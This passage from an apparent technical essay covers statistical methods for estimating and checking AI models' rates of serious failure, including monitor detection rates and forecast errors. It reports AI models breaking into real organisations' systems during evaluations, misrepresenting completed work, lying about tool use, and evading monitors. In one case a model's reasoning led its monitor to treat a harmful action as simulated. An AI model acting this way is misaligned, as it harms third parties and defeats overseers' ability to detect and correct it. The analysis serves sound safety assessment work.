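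Robust analysis reports both ends of the range, whereas a conservative assessor asks only whether the bad end is acceptable. Suppose the developer wants to claim that the rate is no higher than 2 per million. Apart from factors that cancel, the probability of x detections at rate λ is

L(λ) = λ^x · e^(−3λ)

Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts its probability on just two rates. It places the 90% at λ₁, the rate up to 1 per million that predicts the count worst. The remaining 10% goes at λ₂, the rate above 2 that predicts it best. No probability falls between 1 and 2, where it would help the claim. The worst-case confidence is then

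0.9·L(λ₁) / [0.9·L(λ₁) + 0.1·L(λ₂)]

If the developer detects no failures, the least favourable prior has λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ just above 2, because a count of zero is more likely at lower rates. Even under this prior, the count raises confidence to 99.4%.

A single detected failure, however, reduces the worst-case confidence in the claim to zero, and further use without failures cannot restore it. L(λ) then contains the factor λ^x, which shrinks to zero as λ does. The developer's statement allows a prior that puts the 90% on rates arbitrarily close to zero, where a detected failure is practically impossible. One failure rules those rates out and moves all the probability to the other 10%.

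The developer can prevent this by also stating a floor below which the true rate cannot fall, or by saying more about where the 90% lies. The table shows the worst-case confidence that the rate is at most 2 per million.

| What the developer adds to its statement | 0 detections | 1 detection | 3 detections | 11 detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The rate is at least 0.001 per million | 99.4% | 64% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
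| The rate is at least 0.1 per million | 99.4% | 98.9% | 25% | under 0.01% |
| The rate is at least 0.5 per million | 99.4% | 98.9% | 93% | under 0.01% |
| Half the probability lies between 0.5 and 1 per million | 99.8% | 98.0% | 88% | under 0.01% |

A developer could probably defend a floor of 0.001 per million, since few people would expect a language model to fail less than once in a billion sessions. But with that floor, three detections overturn the claim, even though the original estimate predicted three. This happens because the developer has said nothing about rates between 0.001 and 1, so the method rules none of them out.

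For comparison, the Gamma(4, 4) prior gives 98.6% confidence in the claim after 3 detections and 43% after 11. It is less optimistic than the 90% statement, since it puts only 57% of its probability below 1 per million. It still gives higher confidence after 3 detections because it contains much more detail.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, reach the same result for the probability that software will handle its next m demands without failing. They show that after any failure the worst-case probability is zero unless the assessor has divided the possible failure rates into at least three intervals and assigned a probability to each. They anticipate the objection that this is too conservative and call it misguided, because the result shows which unfavourable claims the evidence is too weak to rule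 out.

They also measured how much more testing is needed when an assessor specifies less about the prior. One assessor uses a uniform prior, and another accepts only the probabilities that this prior gives to three intervals. Both want 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will succeed. With no failures, the first needs 4,602 successful demands and the second needs 46,861. With one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320.

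### Conservative inference for autonomous vehicles

Early versions of the method covered only systems that had never failed in operation. Self-driving cars crash, so Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended it to records that include failures. They assume an assessor who has some confidence that a car meets an engineering goal of about 1.09 fatal events per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers in 2013. The assessor is also certain that the rate is at least 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect.

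In a worst-case analysis, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence that a car is far safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million. A widely cited RAND Corporation study, which used no prior knowledge, put the figure at 275 million. A worst-case analysis can therefore require less testing than a conventional one, but only if the assessor already has good evidence that the car is far safer than a human.

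After a fatality the advantage disappears. The 2020 paper gives the miles needed for 95% confidence in two slightly stricter claims.

| Method | 1 fatality, at most 4.12 per billion miles | 43 fatalities, at most 8.72 per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.95 billion | 6.33 billion |
| Conservative, 90% confidence in the goal | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

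These results depend on the floor. In both cases the required mileage is close to

[k·ln(p/p_l) + ln(19/9)]/p

where k is the number of fatalities, p the claimed limit and p_l the floor. If the assessor lowered the floor from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁸, the requirement would rise from 3.88 to about 5.6 billion miles after one fatality, and from 79 to about 113 billion after 43. Because the floor enters through a logarithm, an assessor need not know it precisely, but each additional failure makes it matter more.

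Zhao and colleagues also find that the number of extra miles needed to compensate for one new fatality approaches a ceiling as the earlier clean record grows. The ceiling is one divided by the engineering goal, or about 9.2 billion miles. This result again assumes a positive floor.

Evidence for a floor on the failure rate is easier to find for some systems than for others. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six data sets in which errors persisted. An assessor could use such results to argue that a similar detector will not be perfect. Salako and Muhammad advise assessors who will not rule out very low failure rates to lower the floor, to zero if necessary, and check how much the conclusion changes.

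The same paper shows that counting several kinds of failure together can make the result more optimistic, even though the method guarantees the worst case for the data it receives. Its example is a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Suppose the assessor has a floor for the total failure rate but not for each kind of failure. If the record shows only that one failure occurred, later successes can restore confidence. If it shows that the failure was a missed danger, worst-case confidence falls to zero permanently, because the assessor had not ruled out a reliable monitor that never misses dangers. A developer that pools lying about tool use with other serious failures would have the same problem and would need a floor for each kind.

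### Are the ranges too wide to use?

After 11 detections, the 90% statement allows any confidence from almost 0% to 100% that the rate is at most 2 per million. The upper end is possible because the remaining 10% of the probability could lie entirely between 1 and 2 per million. The range for the average rate is too wide to plan around. Without a floor, one detection raises its upper end to one failure per session, the highest rate in the model, even though nearly all of the developer's sessions have passed without a detected failure.

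The defence is that a wide range correctly reports how little the developer has committed to, and that the developer can narrow it with more evidence. Also stating where half the probability lies raised the worst-case confidence after 3 detections from 0% to 88%. Deployment data showing 110 failures in 100 million sessions would narrow the Walter and Augustin range from 1.36–3.25 to 3.00–3.61 per million. Even a wide range can settle some questions. With 8 or more detections, every prior in that set gives an updated average above the developer's original 1 per million.

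Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, doubt that choosing the set more carefully can fully solve the problem. They find that robustness and learning are to some degree opposed. If the analyst tightly limits the probability that each prior gives to the data, the answers are stable but nothing can be learned. Relaxing the limit allows learning but makes the answers brittle. They trace this to finding the worst prior after seeing the data. The collapse after one detection is an extreme example, since the prior that caused it gave that detection almost no chance under the safe rates.

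With a single prior, the best plan made before the data arrive agrees with the best action chosen afterwards. Augustin explains in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures* that this equivalence fails with a set of priors, so updating every prior separately can lead to inferior decisions. The worst prior may be different for each possible count, while a plan made in advance is evaluated under one prior across all counts.

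Favourable evidence can even seem to increase the amount of further evidence needed. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality and then moves to another. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs about 19 million clean miles there. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than twice the requirement in the first city. They explain that the strong belief in the engineering goal applied only to the first city. The worst-case prior also allows for the first city being exceptionally safe and the second not, and a longer clean record in the first city makes this possibility more credible. A developer with excellent test results but doubts about their relevance is in a similar position.

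### Who chooses the set?

Critics can fairly object that the analyst has replaced an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary set of priors. If the developer raised the maximum prior strength from 8 to 20 million sessions, the lower end of the range after 11 detections would fall from 1.36 to 0.91 per million, and the range would no longer lie entirely above the original estimate. A very wide interval of prior means would also protect a developer from contradiction, as a single vague prior does.

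The shape of the set also matters. Because the rectangle pairs every mean with every strength, it includes Gamma(16, 8), which is equivalent to observing 16 failures in 8 million sessions. The developer's tests were equivalent to only 4 failures in 4 million, so it is unclear what evidence would support such a firm belief in a rate of 2 per million. According to an abstract for a workshop at Durham University, rectangular sets may represent prior beliefs poorly for several reasons. A developer could exclude the corners it considers implausible, but it would have to justify the new boundary.

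Walter and colleagues suggest setting the minimum prior strength at 1 or 2 observations and choosing the maximum by how quickly the range should shrink when prior and data agree. If the maximum equals the amount of new data, the range halves. For the developer, this would mean a maximum of 3 million sessions, and after 11 detections the range would be 2.08 to 3.25 per million instead of 1.36 to 3.25. However, this rule ties the strength of the prior to how long the model has been in use, which has nothing to do with the quality of the tests.

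It would be better to set the bounds from the evidence before release and publish them with the estimate. The developer still has to make a judgement, but an interval for the prior strength is easier to defend than a single value, and readers can recalculate the range with their own bounds. The developer cannot be completely neutral about a failure rate. Walter and colleagues can express near-ignorance about a survival probability by letting its prior mean range from almost 0 to almost 1. But if the developer let the prior mean of the failure rate go up to 1,000 failures per million, the upper end of the range after 3 detections would be about 728.

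## Whether the counts or the assumed detection rate are at fault

Every approach so far has changed only the prior on the failure rate. The developer has still assumed that it catches three failures in ten. If it catches all of them, 11 detections in 10 million sessions are about as many as its pre-release estimate implies.

### What a surprising count puts in doubt

The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks the term "prior-data conflict" is misleading. In *It's not "prior-data conflict"* (2025), he argues that data conflict with a prior only through the model an analyst assumes for the data, so the conflict is between a prior model and a data model. His example is the "Mississippi miracle", a steady rise in fourth-grade reading scores after the state changed its education policy. Sceptics recall earlier reforms whose dramatic gains came from selection or manipulated data, and they treat the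 new policy as a random draw from the population of school reforms. Believers treat the scores as unbiased measurements of a series that would have stayed roughly flat without the policy. Either model could be wrong. For instance, if schools held back more weak readers in third grade, the scores could be accurate but misleading.

In the running example, the prior model is the claim that the test conversations resemble deployment, so that Gamma(4, 4) describes the released model. The data model connects the failure rate to the recorded failures. It consists of the Poisson formula, the 10 million sessions, the detection rate of 0.3 and the rule for what counts as a failure. The conflict p-value of 0.74% for 11 detections is calculated assuming both models are correct, so a low value is evidence against the combination and does not show that the estimate in particular is wrong.

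A defender of the estimate can also argue that it has more evidence behind it than the detection rate does. The estimate rests on the equivalent of 4 million fully observed sessions, while the detection rate is the product of two rough figures. When two assumptions together predict badly, it is reasonable to suspect the one with less evidence. Evans and Moshonov's test of the sampling model cannot settle which one is wrong, because it does not detect a constant error in d.

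### Other faults in the count

The exposure, the definition of a failure, duplicate reports and dependence between failures can also distort the comparison. A search by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how large these effects can be. The search covered evaluation runs, not customer deployment, so its results do not measure how often released models fail.

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model tries to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs, because one model attacked the same company in four of them.

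Six runs in 141,006 is about 43 per million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking. A fourth incident brought the total to seven runs, or about 0.015 per million. The first rate is nearly 3,000 times the second, although they describe almost the same events. A developer should therefore count only sessions in which the failure could have occurred, and use the same rule before and after release. If 20 million sessions in the running example's deployment were relevant, the probability of 11 or more detections would be 12%.

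A monitor may also miss some exposure entirely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for those chats for eleven months. A developer that relied on such filters to find failures would have to set d to zero for that traffic.

The definition of a failure matters just as much. Anthropic's larger search found no other cases of similar or worse severity, but a month later *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) described several kinds of milder misconduct, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) covers a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute saw unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs. If a developer's estimate covered only break-ins but its deployment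 count included unwanted form submissions, the difference in definitions alone could produce a conflict.

An incident's classification can also change later. In July Anthropic judged the three incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had false information about their surroundings. By September it had concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and interpreted the evidence in a biased way. A count of misaligned behaviour could therefore have risen from zero to three without any new incident.

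Duplicates are easier to correct. A user and an automated grader may both report the same failure. If four of the 11 reports were duplicates, seven failures would remain. The upper-tail probability would then be 7.9%, which is not a conflict at the 5% level.

Dependence between failures is harder to see in a list. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Suppose the detected failures in the running example always came in groups of four with a common cause. The 12 detections would then be three events, compared with the 0.75 the developer expected. The probability of at least three such events is 5.4%, compared with 0.39% for 12 or more independent detections.

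An audit should look for errors that understate the failure rate as well as errors that overstate it. If the developer had included irrelevant sessions in its exposure, or dismissed genuine failures as duplicates, the true failure rate would be higher than the rate calculated from 11 detections.

### When the detection rate is uncertain

If the developer considers values of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 for d equally likely, the prior predictive distribution is the average of three negative binomial distributions, one for each value of d. Bayes' rule then updates the beliefs about both d and λ.

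| Detections | Upper tail, d = 0.3 | Upper tail, d uncertain | Probability that d = 1 | Average rate, d = 0.3 | Average rate, d uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1% | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 51% | 52% | 17% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 4.5% | 22% | 79% | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| 12 | 0.39% | 11% | 97% | 2.29 | 1.18 |
| 17 | 0.01% | 4.5% | over 99% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 30 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | over 99% | 4.86 | 2.43 |

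The 5% threshold rises from 8 detections to 17, and the 1% threshold from 11 to 24. Part of the rise comes from the values chosen for d, which average 0.47. If d were known to be 0.47, the 5% threshold would be 12, so uncertainty about d accounts for the increase from 12 to 17.

Between 3 and 8 detections, the updated average hardly moves, because the model attributes the extra failures to good monitoring. The odds on d = 1 against d = 0.3 follow a simple rule:

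odds = (1/16) · (5/3)^x

With zero detections, the odds would favour the lower detection rate by 16 to 1. Each detected failure multiplies the odds on perfect detection (d = 1) by 5/3, so after 12 detections the odds favour perfect detection by about 29 to 1. The model therefore assigns d = 1 a probability of 97% and estimates the failure rate at 1.18 per million, close to the developer's original figure.

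The estimate of undetected failures changes even more. With d fixed at 0.3, 12 detections imply that about 16 other serious failures went unnoticed. With d uncertain, the expected number falls to about 0.5, because the monitors then probably catch nearly all serious failures.

The robust mixture prior does not prevent this. With 10% prior weight on the wide component and d fixed at 0.3, 12 detections were enough to overturn the estimate by making the wide component more probable. With d uncertain, the same 12 detections raise the wide component's probability only from 10% to 11%, and overturning the estimate takes 27. There is still a 5% probability that the tests were irrelevant and the monitors catch only one failure in ten, in which case the failure rate is near 12 per million.

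Allowing for uncertainty about the detection rate d therefore makes it less likely that a sound estimate will be wrongly rejected, but it also makes a wrong estimate much harder to detect. If the true rate is 3.67 per million and d is 0.3, the chance of reaching the 5% threshold falls from 86% to 6%.

### Why the counts cannot decide

The 97% comes from the priors, not from evidence about the monitors. Twelve detections in 10 million sessions fit a failure rate of 1.2 per million with perfect detection, a rate of 4 with d = 0.3, and a rate of 12 with d = 0.1. The Poisson probability of the count is the same in all three cases, as Bradshaw and Blei's point about under-reporting implies. The first explanation has the highest posterior probability because Gamma(4, 4) gives much more probability to rates near 1.2 than to rates near 4, while the developer's prior on d is the same at all three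 detection rates. When two explanations fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule revises the quantity the analyst was less sure about.

More deployment data would not distinguish a low failure rate from a low detection rate. If detections kept arriving at 1.2 per million sessions indefinitely, the odds on d = 1 against d = 0.3 would settle at about 590 to 1, which depends only on the prior densities at failure rates of 1.2 and 4. Under the polynomial-tailed prior, the odds would settle at about 11 to 1. The developer's confidence in its monitors would therefore depend on the tail of its prior on the failure rate, for which it has very little evidence.

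The defence of the estimate is weaker than it first seemed, since a developer could use the same argument to excuse almost any count. The detection rate could also be lower than assumed. If the monitors catch only one failure in ten, 11 detections are far more alarming than they are at d = 0.3. A surprising count is a good reason to investigate the detection rate, but the developer needs separate evidence of good detection before using it to explain the count.

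### Splitting the model to find the conflict

Statisticians face the same difficulty when they combine many imperfect sources, for instance to estimate how many people have a disease. They draw their model as a graph, with a node for each quantity and arrows for the assumed dependencies. In the running example, arrows run from λ and d to the detected count x. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2013) extends node-splitting, a technique Marshall and Spiegelhalter proposed in 2007. The analyst replaces one node with two copies, gives each copy a separate part of the evidence, and tests whether the two agree.

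To split λ at d = 0.3, the developer gives one copy, λ_a, only its pre-release estimate, Gamma(4, 4). The other copy, λ_b, gets only the count. With 11 detections and a Jeffreys prior, its distribution is Gamma(11.5, 3). The one-sided conflict p-value is

c = P(λ_a ≥ λ_b)

which comes to 0.54%, close to the 0.74% from the prior predictive check.

Splitting λ adds little when there is only one count. The developer could instead split d, comparing its evidence about the monitors with the detection rate implied by the estimate and the count. But the count depends on λ and d only through their product, so both splits detect the same disagreement, and neither shows whether the estimate, the count or the evidence about the monitors is wrong.

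Finding where a conflict lies requires more sources of evidence than unknown quantities. In one example, Presanis and colleagues use 12 data sources to estimate nine unknowns about HIV among women attending prenatal clinics. They compare each source with what the other 11 imply. Two sources clearly disagree with the rest, and both concern women who inject drugs.

A developer can obtain similar redundancy by monitoring several kinds of failure with one system. Suppose it has a Gamma(4, 4) estimate for each of five kinds, with a common d again equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3 or 1. It detects 3 failures of each of four kinds and 11 of the fifth. The first four counts together raise the probability that d = 0.3 to 97%. Given those counts, the probability of 11 or more detections of the fifth kind is 1.0%, compared with 14% without them. This suggests that the conflict is specific to the fifth kind,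 and the updated average for that kind is 2.0 per million, compared with 1.1 without the other four counts.

If the developer had detected 11 failures of each kind, each count would have multiplied the odds of perfect detection by about 17, and a shared error in d would be a natural explanation. Unrepresentative test conversations could also explain the counts, because they could make all five estimates too low.

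A conflict can stay hidden, as it did in an influenza study by Presanis and colleagues. They model several surveillance counts as binomial, with a separate detection probability for each, as the running example does. Their full model fitted the data, but only because the update had pushed the share of infections with symptoms into an implausibly low range. The developer's 97% probability of perfect detection is a similar result, and anyone who finds flawless monitors hard to believe has reason to suspect a problem elsewhere in the model.

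In the same study, comparing two groups of evidence on the number of people with symptoms revealed a conflict for children but not for adults. The adult data in one group were too imprecise to reveal a conflict. A developer with poor evidence about the detection rate d should also expect to find no conflict, and should not report this as agreement.

Presanis and colleagues also describe a "cut", which lets information flow through the graph in only one direction, and use it for quantities of secondary interest. A developer could use a cut to keep the deployment count from affecting the probabilities of different values of d. After 12 detections, the three detection rates would remain equally likely, the average failure rate would be 2.21 per million, and the expected number of undetected failures would be about 15. This departs from strict Bayesian updating, because the count carries information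 about d once λ has a prior. The departure seems worthwhile when that information depends on the disputed estimate.

Presanis and colleagues warn that using node-splitting to test every node creates a multiple-testing problem, and that the tests may be correlated because different splits share evidence. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) adjusts for testing many splits together. According to *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025), the interpretation depends on which measure of conflict the analyst uses, and node-splitting does not make full use of statistics that could characterise the conflict. Even when a split shows where the evidence disagrees, the analyst still has to find the cause.

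### Evidence about detection from outside the counts

The most direct way to check the detection rate d is to plant failures. Suppose the developer inserts 40 artificial failures into its traffic and the monitors catch 12. This supports a d of about 0.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The 5% threshold then rises only from 8 detections to 9, and the updated average after 12 detections of real failures is about 2.1 per million. A fairly small test therefore removes most of the ambiguity, provided the planted failures are as hard to find as real ones.

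That condition is difficult to meet because a developer can plant only failures it has imagined. Anthropic says, for example, that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Fully reviewing randomly chosen sessions instead avoids this bias but is impractical for rare failures. At one failure per million sessions, reviewing 100,000 sessions would find 0.1 failures on average.

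A developer can also estimate the detection rate of one search for failures by running a second and calculating what share of the failures it finds were also found by the first. This is called a capture–recapture study, and Presanis and colleagues took their detection probability for influenza deaths from one. The method requires the two searches to be independent, so that a case missed by one is no more likely than any other case to be missed by the other.

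Anthropic's two scans seem to offer a chance to apply it. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Its agentic search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August, while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents. The first scan had found three of these four, but its detection rate was not necessarily three in four.

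The four incidents are only the ones Anthropic knows about, and the total number is unknown. The second scan was not an independent attempt to find them, because Anthropic designed and began it after discovering all four. Both searches also relied on AI models, which may share blind spots. Any incident that both searches missed is left out of the denominator, which makes the detection rate look higher than it was.

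When Anthropic tested new offline monitors on the known incidents, the monitors would have missed the one it considers most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. If the same reasoning that leads a model to do harm also misleads its monitors, d may be lowest for the failures that matter most. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught these behaviours, but testing on known incidents does not show whether they would catch failures that nobody has found.

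Finding three out of four incidents would be weak evidence about the detection rate even if those four were all the incidents that occurred. The exact 95% interval would run from 19% to 99% if the four were independent, but they were not, because the first search missed the fourth along with the whole set of transcripts it was in. The fraction therefore mixes the chance that a search covers the right transcripts with the chance that it detects an incident in the transcripts it covers. Counting runs instead of incidents changes the figure to six out of seven.

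The detection rate also depends on when someone counts. Anthropic had found none of these incidents before the July review, and it reports that the two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions either. The January incident remained unknown for about seven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) points out that legal duties to report serious incidents begin only once a company knows of them. (The article suggests that Anthropic needed the larger scan to find the four, but Anthropic says it had already found them.) A developer that compares a count with its estimate three months after release needs the detection rate for those three months, which may be much lower than the rate after a long retrospective search.

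These searches covered evaluations and other internal records that Anthropic could read in full, so they provide no estimate of d for customer sessions.

### How an overstated detection rate favours the developer

If the monitors catch three failures in ten but the developer states that they catch them all, the 5% threshold rises from 8 detections to 22. At a true failure rate of 3.67 per million, the developer will detect about 11 failures, and the chance of reaching the threshold falls from 86% to 0.2%. The developer expected to detect 10, so its forecast appears accurate even though the true failure rate is almost four times its estimate. This happens because overstating the detection rate nearly cancels out underestimating the failure rate.

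The same overstatement makes a low count look like stronger evidence of safety than it is. With 3 detections, the updated average failure rate is 0.50 per million at the stated detection rate and 1.00 at the real one. The developer would claim 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per million, when the correct figure is 55%. If its original estimate was exactly right, about seven serious failures have gone unnoticed, while its report implies there were none.

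A low failure count can expose an exaggerated d. If a developer claims perfect detection, the probability of reporting at most one failure is 2.6% under its own assumptions. But if the risk estimate is right and d is really 0.3, a count that low will occur only about one time in five. It is even less likely if the failure rate is higher, so the check is least useful when the exaggeration hides the most harm.

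Ignoring d would create a different bad incentive. A developer that improves its monitoring will find more failures, and readers who look only at the raw count will think its model has become worse. Developers should get credit for good detection, but only for the rate they have demonstrated. They should also state that rate before they see the counts, because a developer that has just seen 12 failures has an obvious reason to overstate it.

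### Detection rates for the next model

A well-measured detection rate can go out of date when the developer releases a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, and that it can sometimes evade monitors. OpenAI had warned about this kind of change.

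These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they do not show that it evades monitoring in ordinary use. OpenAI's other tests suggest that the new model is less likely to break safety restrictions. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of the released model, which could raise the detection rate, d. The net effect on d is unclear, and a developer could not infer it from the previous model's rate.

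If the detection rate d fell from 0.3 to 0.15 while the true failure rate rose from 1 to 2 per million sessions, the developer would still expect to detect 3 failures in 10 million sessions, but the expected number of undetected failures would rise from 7 to 17. A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by running one grader on the same model before and after release, but comparing different models requires measuring d again. OpenAI adds in the system card's change log that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

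## How far AI developers' forecasts have missed

The tail of a prior, the weight on a wide component and the bounds on a set of priors all depend on how wrong pre-release estimates tend to be. OpenAI's deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model responds to conversations that users had with its predecessor, has produced a small record of these errors.

### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine involve misaligned conduct, such as claiming to have finished work that the model has not done. The team then graded about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026.

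The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore could not have influenced the forecasts, although the final forecasts were not strictly pre-release estimates.

The main registered test compared the simulation's forecasts with a naive forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a small value would have favoured the simulation). The team had first entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts by mistake as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the result look more promising, with the simulation scoring better in 12 categories and p = 0.20.

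The simulation did better where rates changed. It came closer than the naive rule in eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine steadier ones. Over three releases, 13 disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

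The table gives the forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, starting with the largest underestimate.

| Category | Forecast | Observed | Previous model | Observed ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 | 20.7 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 3.54 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 3.03 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 | 2.53 |
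| Claims of real-world experience | 15.4 | 34.5 | 49.0 | 2.24 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 | 1.74 |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 1.68 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | 7.2 | 1.56 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 | 1.55 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 | 1.20 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 1.19 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 | 1.04 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 1.00 |
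| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 11.4 | 13.3 | 0.95 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 281.2 | 259.1 | 256.0 | 0.92 |
| Evaluation awareness | 2.7 | 2.2 | 10.3 | 0.81 |
| Confirmation hacking | 22.6 | 17.6 | 45.0 | 0.78 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 | 0.73 |
| Claims of background work | 12.1 | 8.3 | 16.0 | 0.69 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 0.67 |

The forecasts' median error was a factor of about 1.5, counting overestimates and underestimates alike. Five forecasts missed by more than a factor of two, all of them too low. The worst by far was the forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search.

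The naive rule of reusing the previous model's rates has almost the same median error as the simulation. It was off by more than a factor of two in seven categories, compared with five for the simulation, but its largest error was smaller, at about fivefold. A developer that cares mainly about avoiding very large errors might therefore have done better with the naive rule.

### What the errors suggest about the prior

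Suppose that the logarithm of observed ÷ forecast follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its centre, so a median error of 1.5 implies

σ = ln(1.5)/0.674 ≈ 0.6

This lognormal distribution fits most of the errors well. It implies that a quarter of the 20 forecasts should miss by more than a factor of two, and five did. But the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 20.7, which puts it ln(20.7)/0.6, or about five standard deviations, from the centre. An underestimate that large should occur about once in 4 million forecasts, so the chance of seeing one in 20 independent forecasts is about 1 in 200,000.

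Estimating σ from the median may make it too small, because the median ignores the size of the worst error. The root mean square of all 20 log errors gives a σ of 0.87, but the worst error is still 3.5 standard deviations out, and a miss that large has about a 0.5% chance of occurring in 20 independent forecasts. A lognormal with this larger σ comes closer to the tail of the errors but fits their centre less well.

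The running example's Gamma(4, 4) prior is about right in the centre. Its middle half spans a factor of two, compared with 2.25 for the fitted lognormal. The two distributions differ much more in the probability they assign to large underestimates.

| Chance that the true rate exceeds the estimate by a factor of | 2 | 3.67 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(4, 4) | 4% | 0.03% | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.6 | 12% | 1.5% | 1 in 3 million |
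| Polynomial tail | 11% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Robust mixture, w = 0.1, wide mean 10 | 12% | 7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 forecasts | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The gamma prior is hard to defend given this record. The polynomial-tailed and mixture priors both allow for large misses, but twofold underestimates occurred more often than any prior in the table implies. The forecasts seem to have been biased low as well as imprecise, since the median observed rate was about 1.2 times the forecast.

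Williams and colleagues also made retrospective forecasts for two earlier releases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and published the figures for nine disallowed-content categories in each. Five of those 18 forecasts missed by more than a factor of two, again all too low. The worst miss was for violent wrongdoing by GPT-5.2, forecast at 6.2 per 100,000 and observed at 24.9.

One enormous error in 20 forecasts is little evidence about the shape of the tail. If the forecasts were independent, the exact 95% interval for the frequency of such misses would run from 0.1% to 25%. If the true frequency were 5%, a developer would see no such misses in 20 forecasts about 36% of the time, so a clean record of that length would have been weak evidence of light tails. A single miss is also not enough to distinguish a prior with a heavy tail from a mixture in which the simulation occasionally fails altogether.

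The 20 forecasts are not independent, because they share a model, a simulation, a grader and a source of conversations. One fault could shift many of them together, and the five large underestimates may have had a single cause. The record covers 20 categories but only one release with forecasts that the outcomes could not have influenced.

### Why the simulation missed calculator hacking

Sampling error in the simulation cannot explain the worst miss. The team had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2. If it used all of them, a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three flagged replies. The 95% upper limit on the rate would then be about 4.4 per 100,000, an eighth of the observed 35.2.

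Williams and colleagues split the error into two parts to find its cause. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the simulated replies with the real ones. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference had to come from an unrealistic simulation or from chance. They then measured the effect of a change in what users ask by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated behaviour on its own conversations with that on GPT-5.2's.

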